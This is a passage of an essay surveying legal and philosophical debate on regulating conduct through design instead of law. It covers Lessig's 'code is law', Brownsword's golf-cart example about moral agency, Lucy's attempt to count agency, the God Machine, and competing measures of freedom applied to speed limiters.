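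On an ordinary street, a court could make Martha pay for the dog, but her flowers would still be deadly to other dogs. The town could ban the flowers, which would save the dogs but close her business. Under Dank's proposal, the wind still blows and the dog still eats the petal, but the petal doesn't harm it. Designers who control how a world works can therefore sometimes permit an act and remove its harm, instead of penalizing or blocking the act. For example, Yudkowsky's Sysop refuses to let a man build a laser aimed at his neighbor's house, while a designer who thought like Dank would let him fire it but make the beam harmless.

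Lessig warns that the answer is less simple than it looks. A dog that wandered into Martha's garden would still die. Somebody also has to decide what counts as ownership, for instance when a friend waters the plants while Martha is away, and that person needs the power to change the rule for every other player. Lessig asks when people should use code to remove a problem, and when they should work it out between themselves or punish whoever caused it.

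### Rules without a visible author

Lessig's first worry about code is that it can carry out a policy without anyone having to answer for it. His clearest example is American housing. Until 1948, property deeds could forbid a sale to buyers of a particular race, and by one estimate such clauses closed a quarter of the properties in south Chicago to African Americans. After the Supreme Court struck the clauses down, Lessig writes, local communities kept neighborhoods apart with railroad tracks and with highways that had no easy crossings. The deeds had stated their purpose openly, and opponents could attack them in court, whereas a highway looks like a decision about traffic.

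Design can also change what people think they are entitled to. Grimmelmann takes an example from the lawyer Lee Tien. The door on a telephone booth strengthens a caller's legal claim to privacy. A government that ordered booths without doors would weaken that claim, but few people would see the order as a rule about privacy. Tien warns that governments could distort the growth of norms in this way.

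Some designs make it harder than others to see who imposed a rule. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build digital networks that the police could tap. Lessig points out that Congress could instead have raised penalties to make up for the lost wiretaps. Callers would notice no difference in their telephones, but the requirement was in a public statute that anyone could read and oppose, whereas a highway planner need not leave any such record.

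Lessig's partial remedy is open code, meaning software whose workings outsiders can inspect. The FBI's Carnivore program, announced in 1997, searched email traffic for a named suspect's messages, with a judge's approval. Its maker kept the code secret, so the government had to ask the public to trust that the program collected nothing else. Lessig argues that the state should use open code when it invades people's privacy or counts their votes, though he sees no need for Walmart to publish the software in its cash registers. Inspecting a program might still not reveal why someone wanted it to work as it does.

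### Limits that came from the cost of enforcement

He also worries about freedoms that people have only because a rule against them would be too burdensome to enforce. He imagines an FBI program that spreads across the internet and searches every hard disk for one stolen classified document. The program reports the document if it finds it, and otherwise erases itself without the owner ever learning of the search. The framers of the Fourth Amendment wanted to stop officials from ransacking houses without grounds for suspicion. They could have been protecting people's dignity, which the program may offend, or sparing them disruption, which it doesn't cause. They never had to choose between these reasons, because in 1791 every search was disruptive.

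Copyright has similar gaps. In passages that David Post (2000) quotes in *What Larry Doesn't Get*, Lessig observes that a bookseller cannot offer a lower price to customers who promise to read a book only once, because the seller would have to pay someone to follow them home. Software that controls a digital copy can count the readings, and it can also prevent lending and quotation that copyright law allows. Lessig writes that liberty "depends on regulation remaining expensive".

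A government can make a rule much stricter without changing its wording if it blocks violations instead of fining people for them, which matters when comparing how much the two methods interfere with people's lives. Hardly anyone kept to the speed limit on the New Jersey Turnpike, so speed limiters would have slowed nearly every driver, while the police would have stopped only a few. Legislators who set the limit expecting most drivers to exceed it might want a higher one if cars enforced it exactly.

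### Code alongside law

Lessig is not arguing that code ought to replace law. In 1997 he wrote that code shapes social life differently from law, "not necessarily worse, or better". In the book he accepts that the two differ in important ways, and says only that people can learn something by ignoring the differences for a while. The law blog post *Code Is Law, Or Is It?* took the slogan as lawyers' shorthand for the idea that code is important.

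Lessig also thought law was sometimes the better tool. In an essay, *On liberty in cyberspace*, he discussed RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched users' hard disks and reported to the company that made it. A technical standard might have helped, but he preferred a law that made such data the user's property, so that taking it without permission would be theft. He wanted constitutional values to limit what programmers build, as they limit what Congress enacts.

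### How software differs from a wall

Grimmelmann thought Lessig was wrong to class software as a kind of architecture. He agreed that software resembles a wall in two ways. It is *automated*, because it applies its rules without further work from the programmer, and *immediate*, because it stops an act instead of penalizing it later. But it is also *plastic*, meaning that a programmer can build almost any rule she can state precisely. A virtual soda machine could refuse every customer who had ever shaken another machine, a rule nobody could build into a wall. A legislature could write an equally specific statute, but people would have to apply it.

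Grimmelmann derives four consequences from these properties. One is that software applies rules, which settle cases in advance ("no faster than 25"), rather than standards, which leave room for judgment ("no faster than is reasonable"). Rules work well when consistency matters most, but badly when the right answer depends on something the programmer did not foresee. A program that acts at once also cannot wait for facts that come out later. Grimmelmann was writing when computers could not hold a conversation. A program built on a language model can now take a driver's excuse into account, so the line between rules and standards is less sharp than it was. The program would still have to decide without the evidence that a court could gather afterwards.

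Software can also be opaque. Users see each refusal but have to guess at the rule behind it, and may not realize that anyone made one. Most programs for playing online audio and video had no way to save it, usually because the makers were protecting copyright holders, but a user might assume that such programs just didn't have that feature. Sometimes even the programmers cannot explain a decision. Those who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not fully account for its moves. This does little harm in a chess game, but it is a serious fault where people are entitled to reasons.

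People also cannot ignore software the way they often ignore law. Whaling crews had at least three customs for settling which ship owned a whale, depending on the species, the place and the equipment. Courts did not interfere unless somebody sued. If software had assigned ownership of the whales, it would have applied its own rule every time, and crews who preferred their custom would have had to trade the whales back. So software works best when its rule matches what most people want, or when they can easily undo the result.

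The last consequence is that software is fragile. One mistyped character can open a security hole, and an attacker can try thousands of tricks in the time a lawyer takes to test one loophole. No judge is there to notice when a result is absurd. Grimmelmann therefore considers how much damage a failure would do before he recommends software for a task.

Online marketplaces such as eBay do well on all four counts. Traders want clear terms, and the site explains them. Buyers and sellers can settle details such as shipping by email, and the fees are too small to be worth dodging. If the site goes down, the goods are unharmed, and eBay's policy after a long outage was to extend auctions by 24 hours.

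Digital rights management, software that lets a customer play a song or film but restricts copying, does much worse. It causes *over-blocking*. One electronic edition of the US Constitution could not be printed, and some people's songs stopped working when they moved abroad. Customers have good reason to defeat the software, and they need to succeed only once, because it has no control over an unlocked copy. A Norwegian teenager broke the system that protected DVDs. American law also threatens people who make or distribute tools for breaking such locks, a *supporting restriction* that Grimmelmann reads as an admission that the software cannot prevent copying alone. He discusses proposals for an *override*, which would let customers bypass the software and leave any dispute to the law. He advises caution about digital rights management but does not reject it.

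### Post's defense of private code

Post, a law professor with libertarian sympathies, accepted Lessig's description of how code works but disagreed with him about what should follow from it. Their test case was a blacklist from the late 1990s, on which a private group, the Mail Abuse Prevention System, listed internet providers it thought were helping to spread spam. Other providers could subscribe and delete all mail to or from the listed ones. Lessig called the people behind such efforts vigilantes and said policy should not be made this way. Post thought "activists" was an equally good word. Nobody had to subscribe, and several other groups were fighting spam by different methods.

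Post argues that Lessig assumes commerce will push everyone toward a single design. If it doesn't, people can choose between designs. No law makes bookshops let customers browse, but they do, because customers like it and can go elsewhere. Lessig also argues that code embodies values and that choosing between values is a matter for politics, which would hold even if there were many designs. Post responds by comparing code to the English language, whose grammar and vocabulary shape how people think about one another. Hardly anyone wants a "Ministry of Semantic Propriety" to plan the language's future, which is shaped instead by millions of separate choices. Post also asks what would restrain the collective power that Lessig hopes to use, and finds no details in the book.

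The comparison with English is weaker than it looks, because a language cannot block anything. A speaker who breaks with common usage may puzzle listeners but can still say the sentence, whereas a message to a blacklisted provider disappears. In Post's own example, this would happen to his mail to a woman at a listed provider if his university subscribed to the blacklist, although neither of them had chosen it. Choice also depends on knowing the options. As Lessig (1999) noted in *The Law of the Horse*, a shopper would notice an employee who followed her around a store and timed how long she looked at each shelf, and she could shop elsewhere, but a website can do the same without her knowing. Post's argument is strongest where people can see the rules and leave easily, as they can with a bookshop, and it does not help anyone living under a Sysop.

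Lessig wanted citizens to decide together which values code should protect, but by 2006 he thought neither the courts nor Congress could be trusted with the decision, and he had no other institution to suggest.

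## Whether people remain moral agents when they cannot do wrong

Lessig worried that programmers could write rules that nobody had to answer for. Roger Brownsword's worry applies even to good rules that a democracy has debated and published. People who cannot break a good rule also cannot choose to follow it. He fears that if most good conduct happened because people had no alternative, a society might be safe and orderly without being a moral community.

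### The golf carts at Westways

Brownsword often explains this with a story about golf carts. *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (Brownsword, 2024) sets it at a fictional club called Westways, whose members at first drive the carts carefully. As the membership changes, some people drive onto the greens and damage them, so the club bans carts from the greens and penalizes anyone who breaks the ban. This makes matters worse, because some members treat the fine as the price of driving where they like and feel less obliged to consider other golfers.

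The club then installs cameras. They miss parts of the course, and they record golfers moving a ball a few inches, a kind of cheating nobody had meant to police. Old Joe, who watches the monitors, will ignore what he sees for a couple of beers. The members vote to take the cameras down.

Finally, the club alters the carts. A cart that gets too close to a green sounds an alarm, and if the driver ignores it, the cart stops. Some members used to keep off the greens out of consideration for other golfers, and others to avoid the fine. Now what they think makes no difference, because the carts stop before reaching the greens.

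Brownsword had described the general pattern in a lecture 15 years earlier. According to SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009), published by the Society for Computers and Law, he distinguished signals about what is right, signals about what is in a person's interest and signals about what is possible. Bill Jones, the lawyer who reported the lecture, summed up the danger by saying that people would no longer do the right things for the right reason. Put together with Brownsword's later articles, the argument has five steps:

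1. A moral community needs members who do what is right because it is right, out of respect for one another.
2. Whoever regulates conduct can tell people "you ought to", tell them "it pays you to", or arrange things so that "you can only".
3. A person who can do only one thing does not do it out of respect for anyone.
4. As "you can only" replaces the other two, a growing share of good conduct stops expressing respect.
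5. A community that goes far enough in this direction may stop being a moral one, even if nobody in it ever harms anyone else.

### What potential victims can claim

In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, Beyleveld and Brownsword use a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor to support the idea that motives matter. Vallor imagines an ancient Athens whose laws work so smoothly that the citizens hardly notice them and almost never do wrong. Yet they cannot explain why their actions are good, or what a good life would be. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that nobody could treat these citizens as moral beings.

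However, these Athenians have neither the opportunity to do wrong nor any understanding of right and wrong. The members of Westways have lost only the opportunity, and only for one offense. They still know why the carts stop. Vallor's example therefore shows only that members of a moral community must understand their rules, not that they must be able to break them.

A moral community also owes something to the people whom wrongdoers would hurt. In March 2017 Khalid Masood drove a car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in London. Concrete barriers could have made this impossible, and so taken away his chance to hold back out of respect for the pedestrians. But it is hard to see why people crossing a bridge should bear a deadly risk so that drivers can have that chance.

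Beyleveld and Brownsword take victims' claims seriously and base them on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth starts from the fact that people have purposes. Anyone with a purpose must accept the means it requires or give it up. Some things, such as life, accurate information and a reasonably stable mind, are necessary for any purpose, so everyone has a reason to defend their own hold on them. Gewirth infers that each person must claim a right to these things. Since the only ground for the claim is having purposes, each person must grant the same right to everyone else. The right covers help as well as non-interference.

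Skeptics dispute the last two inferences, because one person's need does not obviously create a duty for anybody else. But most people accept, even without Gewirth's argument, that pedestrians have a right not to be killed while crossing a bridge. If they have that right, a government that could protect them with barriers needs a good reason not to, and the moral development of drivers doesn't seem like one. When an attacker drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the truck's automatic brakes apparently reduced the harm.

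Punishment can also teach people that an act is wrong, and Rich counts the loss of this lesson as a drawback of blocking. The better a block works, the fewer offenders the courts can punish as a lesson to others. Beyleveld and Brownsword agree that trials and well-run prisons can educate, but they point out that the lesson may begin only after the offender has hurt somebody. Most people learn that murder is wrong long before they hear of a murder trial. Rich also sees a possible benefit in blocking, because people may start to regard a nearly impossible act as "not done", although he adds that this is mainly pressure to conform and need not involve any moral belief.

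### Doing right with no alternative

The third step in Brownsword's argument is open to an old objection. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man doesn't know the room is locked and stays because he enjoys the company. Locke thought the man stayed willingly even though he could not have left.

Some golfers at Westways are in a similar position. A woman who has always cared about the greens steers around them as she did before, and the device in her cart never has to stop it. She still acts out of respect for the other members, so a person with only one option can take it for a good reason.

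She has lost a way to show her reason for obeying. Beyleveld and Brownsword treat this as one of two possible losses for people who would have obeyed anyway. The other, which they consider more serious, is that such people may stop seeing obedience as a moral requirement. They think a community can preserve the sense of obligation when harmful acts are made impossible, but only with some effort.

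Rich's argument about who should pay for blocking suggests how the sense of obligation might fade. A person who wants to obey the law but is unsure of its limits normally holds back in case she crosses them. Once she knows that a device will stop anything criminal, she can go ahead and rely on it to stop her. If every car could measure the driver's blood alcohol, someone who has had two glasses of wine, and might once have wondered whether she was fit to drive, could get in and see whether the car starts. An onlooker couldn't distinguish her from a man hoping to drive home drunk, and she would have stopped asking herself whether she was fit to drive, as a considerate driver does. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens.

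Beyleveld and Brownsword also consider people who would break a rule whenever it suited them. Blocking protects others from these opportunists, but it also hides them, because nobody has a reason to talk to someone about an offense he never gets to commit. A community could contain many people who had no respect for others and find out only when a block failed.

### What blocks leave alone and threats displace

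People who are prevented from doing one kind of wrong still have many other moral choices to make. Golfers who cannot drive their carts onto the greens can still cheat by moving the ball, and a driver whose car will not speed can still refuse to let anyone merge. In Yudkowsky's solar system, where the Sysop refuses any violation of another person's rights, people could presumably still be unkind to their friends or forget their parents.

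Brownsword worries about the combined effect of all the measures that make harmful acts impossible. He and Beyleveld value the parts of life that rules govern because people there have to account for what they do, and so learn what they owe one another. Each new measure makes those parts smaller. Neither author says how small they could become before a community stopped being a moral one, and it would be difficult to name a figure.

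The effect on moral agency depends greatly on which choices are removed. Most adults never seriously consider murder, so making it impossible would not change their daily decisions. But most drivers decide how fast to drive past a school, and many decide badly, so a speed limiter would take away more everyday practice in considering others. On this reasoning, Brownsword's argument is weakest for the gravest crimes, where potential victims have the strongest claim to protection.

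Threats of punishment have a similar defect. A driver who slows down because of a speed camera is trying to avoid a fine, and may not think about the children outside the school. Beyleveld and Brownsword accept that heavier penalties and closer surveillance also move a community away from moral reasons, and may crowd them out, as the fine did at Westways. Anyone who opposes blocking because it makes good motives irrelevant has to explain why fines are better.

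One answer is that punishment is rarely certain. On an empty road at night, with no camera, a driver who keeps to 25 is probably doing so because she thinks she should, and she knows this about herself. This answer gets weaker as enforcement improves. If cameras caught every speeding driver, she would have almost no chance to find out whether she would obey without the threat. The loss that worries Brownsword therefore depends on how complete the enforcement is, as well as on whether it prevents the act or threatens punishment.

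### From the 2005 essay to conditions for blocking

Brownsword's position has developed over two decades. In his 2005 essay "Code, Control, and Choice", which Lucy quotes, he described regulators who design an environment, or control the people in it, to produce a "required pattern of behaviour". They then check whether the pattern appears and fix the system if it does not. This description leaves out people's reasons for acting. By the 2009 lecture, he was asking what it would mean for human beings if design replaced law as the main way of directing their conduct.

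Ten years later, Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, discussed a drone sighting near London's Gatwick airport that closed the airport for two days shortly before Christmas 2018. Some people called for stricter rules, and the government announced it would extend the no-fly zone for drones to three miles around airports. Others wanted technology that would make such flights impossible. Brownsword recommended that lawyers treat both rules and technology as tools of regulation.

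In their article of the same year, Beyleveld and Brownsword do not reject blocking outright or see a general reason to treat it as a last resort, but they set three requirements. Blocking must be compatible with the basic conditions that everyone needs in order to act, it must be compatible with the values of the particular community, and the community's members must keep a sense of why the restriction exists. If a community wants to use blocking only when all else fails, others should respect that. Where people reasonably doubt that a measure protects the basic conditions for action, blocking probably should be a last resort, because it also stops people who would disobey on grounds of conscience.

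Beyleveld and Brownsword set stricter tests for preventive measures aimed at particular people or groups. The state must show beyond reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise have committed a serious crime. It must restrict the person no more than is necessary and proportionate, and allow a challenge to the decision. They admit that predictions by algorithm might not yet meet this standard. A barrier on a bridge could never meet it, since it restricts every driver and hardly any of them would have mounted the pavement. Their scheme therefore makes it easier to justify a block on everybody than a block on a few suspects. That may be right when the block barely inconveniences ordinary people, as with a barrier, but it is harder to accept when the block gets in their way every day.

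In his 2024 article, Brownsword describes the choice as a dilemma in which people are unhappy with law, largely because fallible humans make it, apply it and break it, yet are attached to government by humans. He insists most firmly that technology must not undermine the conditions on which any community of agents depends. Beyond that, communities may differ. He notes that airport passengers already pass through gates that open only for a valid boarding pass. In his view, people who can do only what is required are not acting as agents, but they may accept this for the sake of safety.

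In *Law's Imperfect Governance*, Brownsword (2025) warns that people risk dangerous disorder if they abandon law, and a loss of human importance and agency if they rely on technical solutions. *Law, Technology and Governance* (Brownsword, 2025) allows for hybrid forms of government that combine rules with technology. In *Technology As Regulation*, Brownsword predicts that people will resist tools that they do not trust, or that violate dignity and privacy.

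The hardest of his conditions to apply is that people remember the reason for a block. Westways could meet it by putting a notice in every cart. But if no car had broken a speed limit for 50 years, drivers might know the official reason for the limiter without really understanding how speeding used to harm people. Schools could teach them, much as they teach children about diseases that vaccines have made rare, though it is unclear how well that would work.

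### Lucy's attempt to count agency

Lucy argues that technological management would reduce human agency, and his argument does not rely on motives. He counts as an agent anything that has some knowledge of the world, deliberates about it and has some control over how it lives. An agent's plans can be as ordinary as a trip to the supermarket, and many animals are probably agents in this sense.

Lucy calls this the thin view. He distinguishes agency from autonomy, which is the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which to act on. A person who follows every impulse has agency but little autonomy. Someone who has chosen a life of pure contemplation, while other people bring the meals, is autonomous but hardly needs agency. Losing agency can still limit autonomy, because people have to act to carry out their considered choices in the world.

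He then imagines a country that replaces most of its private law (the law of contracts, accidents, trusts and land) with automatic systems. Contracts are carried out automatically on a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter. Electronic boundaries called geofences keep people off land they have no right to enter. Self-driving cars and robot surgeons make no mistakes, so there is nobody to sue for carelessness, and a digital register determines who owns what. People no longer decide whether to honor a contract or how carefully to drive. They also cannot dispute a boundary or an entry in the register unless the designers have provided a way to do so. If nothing else changes, it seems obvious that the country's people have less agency than before.

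One of three objections Lucy considers to this conclusion is that people might use their agency elsewhere. If they no longer had to check contracts or watch the road, they could spend the day as Marx imagined, hunting in the morning and criticizing after dinner. Lucy agrees that this would be a clear benefit if anyone could guarantee it, but he doubts it will happen because the companies now developing the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. Their record is a reason for pessimism about those companies, but it does not show that blocking harmful acts itself reduces agency. For example, a widow who no longer has to sue a dishonest builder may well have more control over her life.

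Another objection is that agency might pass from people to machines, leaving the total unchanged. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt uses the term "data-driven agency" for systems that use data to monitor their surroundings and act on the results, even a program that controls when the heating comes on. Lucy takes the objection more seriously than many philosophers would, and accepts that such systems are agents on his thin view of agency. But he replies that human agency matters more. People, and probably many animals, are valuable in themselves, perhaps because they can set their own ends, whereas machines are tools, valuable only for their uses.

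If, as this reply holds, a machine's agency counts for little because of what a machine is, then the amount of agency in the world is not what matters most. Lucy then has to point to something else about people to explain why it is bad for them to lose their agency. The reply also depends on machines remaining mere tools, so Lucy would need a different answer for a machine that was valuable in itself.

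The remaining objection is that nobody can count agency. Lucy answers with a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. If *F* is the number of actions that a person is free to perform, and *U* is the number that other people prevent her from performing, her overall freedom is

*F* / (*F* + *U*).

To use the formula, one has to decide what counts as a single action. Suppose a man tenses his finger, pulls a trigger, kills a hostage-taker and saves four lives. Carter would count one action, because the man did all this by tensing his finger and could have foreseen the results. Carter also counts kinds of action, such as buying a book, instead of every possible purchase, and he counts only actions that a person could perform in combination.

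Lucy illustrates the method with two people on a street. One of them can walk down the street, take a glass of orange juice from a neighbor's premises and drink it, and walk away. A geofence stops the other from taking the juice. The first person can do all three things and the second only two, so Lucy concludes that the first has more freedom and agency.

Lucy also describes the calculation as subtracting the unavailable actions from the available ones, which can give a different ranking. Someone with 90 available actions and 10 unavailable ones scores 0.9 by the fraction and 80 by subtraction, while someone with 180 available and 60 unavailable scores 0.75 and 120. A change in the law could therefore increase agency by one measure and reduce it by the other.

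A more serious problem for anyone who shares Brownsword's concern is that Carter's method counts only actions that have a place and a time, so it leaves out refraining from an action. Lucy acknowledges this and says that the count will not show the full extent of agency. But refraining is what a block makes unnecessary. A woman who could take the juice and decides to leave it has done what Brownsword most wants to preserve, and the method does not count her decision.

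A count of people's options should also include those of the juice's owner, who can't drink it if a thief does. A geofence that removes one option from the thief may save one for her, leaving the total unchanged. A murder victim loses every action she might have performed for the rest of her life, so anyone who wanted as much agency in the world as possible would have a strong reason to block murder, provided that the block did not prevent many other actions.

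Lucy ends by raising a version of this challenge himself, asking why people should regret losing agency if what they lose is mostly the opportunity to break the law. He suggests that one might have to value agency for its own sake, even when it leads people to do wrong, but says little to defend that view. *Agency in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a book chapter that also considers turning private law over to AI, finds few grounds for optimism about doing so.

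### Why law may survive

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree with Brownsword that a device which leaves people only one option gives them no guidance. They argue that guidance tells people what others expect of them and puts some pressure on them to comply. It is *normative*, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do, only while people can still disobey in practice. Hildebrandt uses the word more broadly, speaking of "technological normativity" even when a device rules out all other choices.

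This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. Ződi and Bódig's definition explains why the altered golf cart does not guide its driver, but it does not prove that the driver has no moral reason for what she does. Locke's man, for example, has a reason to stay even though the lock on his door does not guide him.

Ződi and Bódig disagree with Lucy about the future of law. In earlier work, Lucy described modern law as treating people as identical abstract beings, judging them by the same general standards and accepting only a few excuses. Technological management does none of this, and he expected traditional law to end up in the "dustbin of history". Ződi and Bódig think this exaggerates how new the situation is. They expect the balance between different ways of directing behavior, including code, to shift.

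One of their reasons is that a law guides many people besides those whose conduct it regulates. Officials have to apply it, companies have to organize themselves to comply, and legislators have to follow higher rules when they write it. Traffic rules could not work if most of the population resisted them. The same seems true of a block. A speed limiter leaves the driver no decision about speed, but legislators still have to set the limits lawfully, engineers have to program the limiters honestly, and inspectors have to resist bribes, and all of them can do wrong. A society that used speed limiters would still need moral agents, though in fewer places, and the ordinary driver would have less to do with keeping the roads safe.

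Lucy's imagined country would need such people too. Somebody would have to correct the land register when a clerk had entered the wrong name, or decide whether a robot surgeon's patient had really consented. Lucy gives these people little attention in his thought experiment, so he probably overstates how much human agency would disappear. He may still be right about the average citizen, who would live with the results of these people's decisions and make fewer of her own.

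### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about changing people instead of their surroundings. In 2011 the bioethicist John Harris criticized proposals to improve people's morals with drugs or genetic changes. He drew on *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argued that virtue depends partly on this freedom, because people who could not choose to do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right.

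Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that makes people abandon any intention to commit murder, torture or rape, partly in reply to Harris. They argued that the machine would leave people free to act morally. It never interferes with a person who does not form such an intention, so her decisions remain her own. The same reasoning applies in the case of the locked room. They accepted that the machine would reduce the freedom of people who did form such intentions, but they thought that freedom is only one value among several and that the lives of the victims could outweigh it.

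In their wider defense of moral enhancement, they added that very good people are already unable to do some things. A kind woman could not bring herself to torture a child, and nobody thinks less of her for it. A defender of Harris can answer that her inability comes from her own judgment and feelings, because she sees what torture would do to the child. A cruel man under the God Machine can't do it either, but only because the machine stops him, so his inability is no sign of goodness.

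Blocking only the outward act would preserve more of what Harris values than the God Machine does. A man who sets out to kill his neighbor in Yudkowsky's solar system forms the intention, tries to carry it out and gets an error message. He knows what he tried to do and can feel ashamed of it, and if other people find out, they can blame him or try to change his mind. In this sense he has been free to fall, although he hurts nobody. The God Machine removes the intention without his noticing, so he has nothing to regret and may go on believing he is gentle.

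The secrecy would affect innocent people as well. Someone who had never wanted to hurt anyone could not be sure of it, because she would not remember the times the machine had changed her mind. Drivers with a speed limiter do not have this problem, since they can feel when it stops the car from going faster. A version of the God Machine that told people whenever it acted would remove much of the doubt, though it would still alter their decisions.

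The two methods may be equally good for the victim, who is safe whether her enemy tries to kill her and fails or forgets that he wanted to try. But they have different effects on would-be offenders and on everyone's knowledge of themselves. If a society can have either kind of protection, this difference is a reason to prefer the one that blocks only the act.

### Rich on freedom of thought

Michael Rich makes a similar distinction for a different reason. In *The Perfect Non-Crime* (August 2012), he discussed a government-funded program to develop automatic alcohol locks for cars and asked whether such inventions would wrongly deprive people of their freedom. His answer, reported in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, depends on how the law defines a crime.

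For most familiar crimes, including murder, robbery and arson, the law requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. A few others, such as drunk driving and selling tainted drugs, are strict-liability offenses, which have no such requirement. Rich thought that a government could make strict-liability offenses impossible without unduly burdening anyone's freedom. For most other crimes, he thought perfect prevention was too great a threat to people's right to be "free in our thoughts, even when those thoughts turn to crime." He did not claim that people have a right to commit those crimes.

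In his fuller article, Rich explains that a sensor can measure alcohol, but a device meant to stop only crimes requiring a guilty mind would have to assess what a person intended. He also contrasts blowing into a tube before starting the car, a minor imposition, with a drug that everyone had to take to suppress antisocial urges, which he expects most people would find "exceedingly intrusive".

However, whether a crime requires a guilty mind is only a rough guide to whether preventing it threatens freedom of thought. The threat depends on whether the method has to read or change what people think. Burglary requires a guilty mind, yet bars on every window would prevent much of it without reading anyone's thoughts, and Rich himself notes that bars collect no information. Conversely, a government could try to prevent drunk driving, a strict-liability offense, with a drug that removed the desire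 to drink.

On this revised test, the God Machine is the clearest case of what Rich fears, because it does both. A speed limiter does neither. A device to prevent murder could fall on either side, depending on how it worked. One that read intentions could distinguish an attacker from a person defending herself, but it would have to monitor both people's minds. One that stopped every deadly blow would leave their thoughts alone, but it might also stop her from saving her own life.

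## Whether blocking interferes with more or less of life than punishment

A law against murder leaves people able to use deadly force in self-defense, while a device that stopped every deadly blow would not. But enforcing the law takes detectives, searches and prisons, which disrupt many lives, including those of some people who have hurt nobody. Which method interferes more depends on what counts as interference. Philosophers have given at least four answers, and they disagree even about whether a speed limit counts.

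### Four measures of the same speed limit

Suppose one town fines drivers $200 for driving 40 past the school, and in another town every car has a limiter that holds it to 25.

Hillel Steiner, one of the two philosophers whose counting method Lucy borrowed, thinks people lose freedom only when somebody makes an act impossible. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people who obey the law out of fear were at liberty to disobey it. By this measure, the limiter removes the freedom to drive at 40, but the threat of a fine removes no freedom. Even on Steiner's view, though, carrying out a threat often removes freedom, because it makes some acts impossible. An officer who pulls a driver over stops her from going on, and a judge who jails her stops her from doing almost everything else.

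Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that freedom is the absence of prevention, but they count combinations of acts. Someone who is free to go to the park today, and free to go to the beach, may not be free to do both if they are far apart. Similarly, a driver who is certain to be fined $200 for driving at 40 can drive at 40 or keep her $200, but she cannot do both. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) measures a person's overall freedom by such combinations, so a threat reduces it.

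The driver starts with four combinations, since she can drive at 40 or 25 and can keep her $200 or give it up. A fine she is sure to receive removes one of them, driving at 40 and keeping the money. The limiter removes both combinations that include driving at 40, so it takes away everything the fine does and also the option of speeding and paying the $200. The value of being able to speed and accept the penalty depends on how severe the penalty is and the chance of being caught. If police catch one speeder in a hundred, she has a 99 percent chance of speeding and keeping her money. If speeding always led to life in prison, she could still speed, but she would have to give up almost everything else she wanted, so the threat would remove nearly as much as the limiter.

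The political philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with unchecked power. Kramer reports that Pettit considers a person unfree if someone else is able to dominate her, even if they never do. Drivers in both towns could be unfree in this sense. An officer who can choose which speeders to stop has some power over all of them, and Rich notes that race or personal dislike can affect the choice. A limiter removes the officer's choice, but whoever can alter its map of speed limits has power over every driver in town. Public limits that drivers can challenge in court would reduce both kinds of power.

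Kramer objects to Pettit's view with the example of a man who is strong enough to exploit his neighbors but too shy ever to do it. Kramer thinks such a man hardly reduces their freedom, whereas Pettit's view implies that he reduces it severely. Yudkowsky's Sysop resembles this man on a much larger scale. If it really had no wish to meddle, the people living under it would be very free by Kramer's measure but unfree by Pettit's, however well it behaved, because nobody could check its power.

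Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a wrong is an obstacle to somebody else's freedom, so force that removes the obstacle is consistent with freedom. If driving at 40 past a school wrongs the children by endangering them, this argument justifies both a fine and a speed limiter. Speeding isn't always wrong, though. A court can excuse a father who speeds to hospital with an injured child, but a limiter would hold him back too, and Kant's argument doesn't justify that.

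Steiner, Carter and Kramer would all say that blocking a single driver from breaking a single rule removes more freedom than punishing the driver afterwards. Pettit and Kant would first ask who controls the block and whom it stops.

Garnett doubts that counting options can capture everything people lose. He imagines someone who has a chip put in another person's heart that can kill them at the press of a button, and uses the threat to make them a servant. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and the victim obeys for another five. Counting options implies that the victim became free when the chip failed, because disobeying was then safe. Garnett replies that the victim is under the other person's control for all ten years, and that this is also a loss of freedom.

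An empty speed-camera box is a much milder case. It doesn't block or fine anyone, but drivers who slow down for it are acting under a threat. A speed limiter removes an option without frightening anyone. If Garnett is right, threats and blocks take away partly different things, so we can't use a single total to decide which takes more. He also argues that changing a person's desires need not remove any options. If we counted only options, we would therefore have to rate a drug that weakened drivers' wish to speed as milder than a $200 fine, and few people would accept that ranking.

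### Comparing whole systems

The comparison so far has covered one driver and one act, but enforcement affects many other acts and people. A fuller comparison must count the acts each method removes, the harmless acts it blocks or punishes, the *supporting restrictions* it needs and the people it affects.

Kramer points out that a government can forbid an act while permitting every step that leads up to it. But making the act impossible requires somebody to intervene at the last moment or prevent an earlier step. The law can forbid poisoning and still allow everyone to buy weedkiller, but a government that wanted to make poisoning impossible might have to stop shops from selling it. One of Rich's examples is a database of purchases that stops people from buying the ingredients of explosives. The speed limiter is unusually precise because it acts at the last moment and on the forbidden act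 itself.

Governments that rely on punishment also punish steps taken before a harmful act, though banning the act doesn't require this. *Lex Machina* (Gavaghan, 2017) describes a trend toward "pre-crime" measures, including new offenses for preparing a crime and the detention of people for what they might do. A law against preparing an attack usually affects fewer people than a block on buying the ingredients, because prosecutors have to prove the buyer's intent. But it can put someone in prison for an attack that might never have happened.

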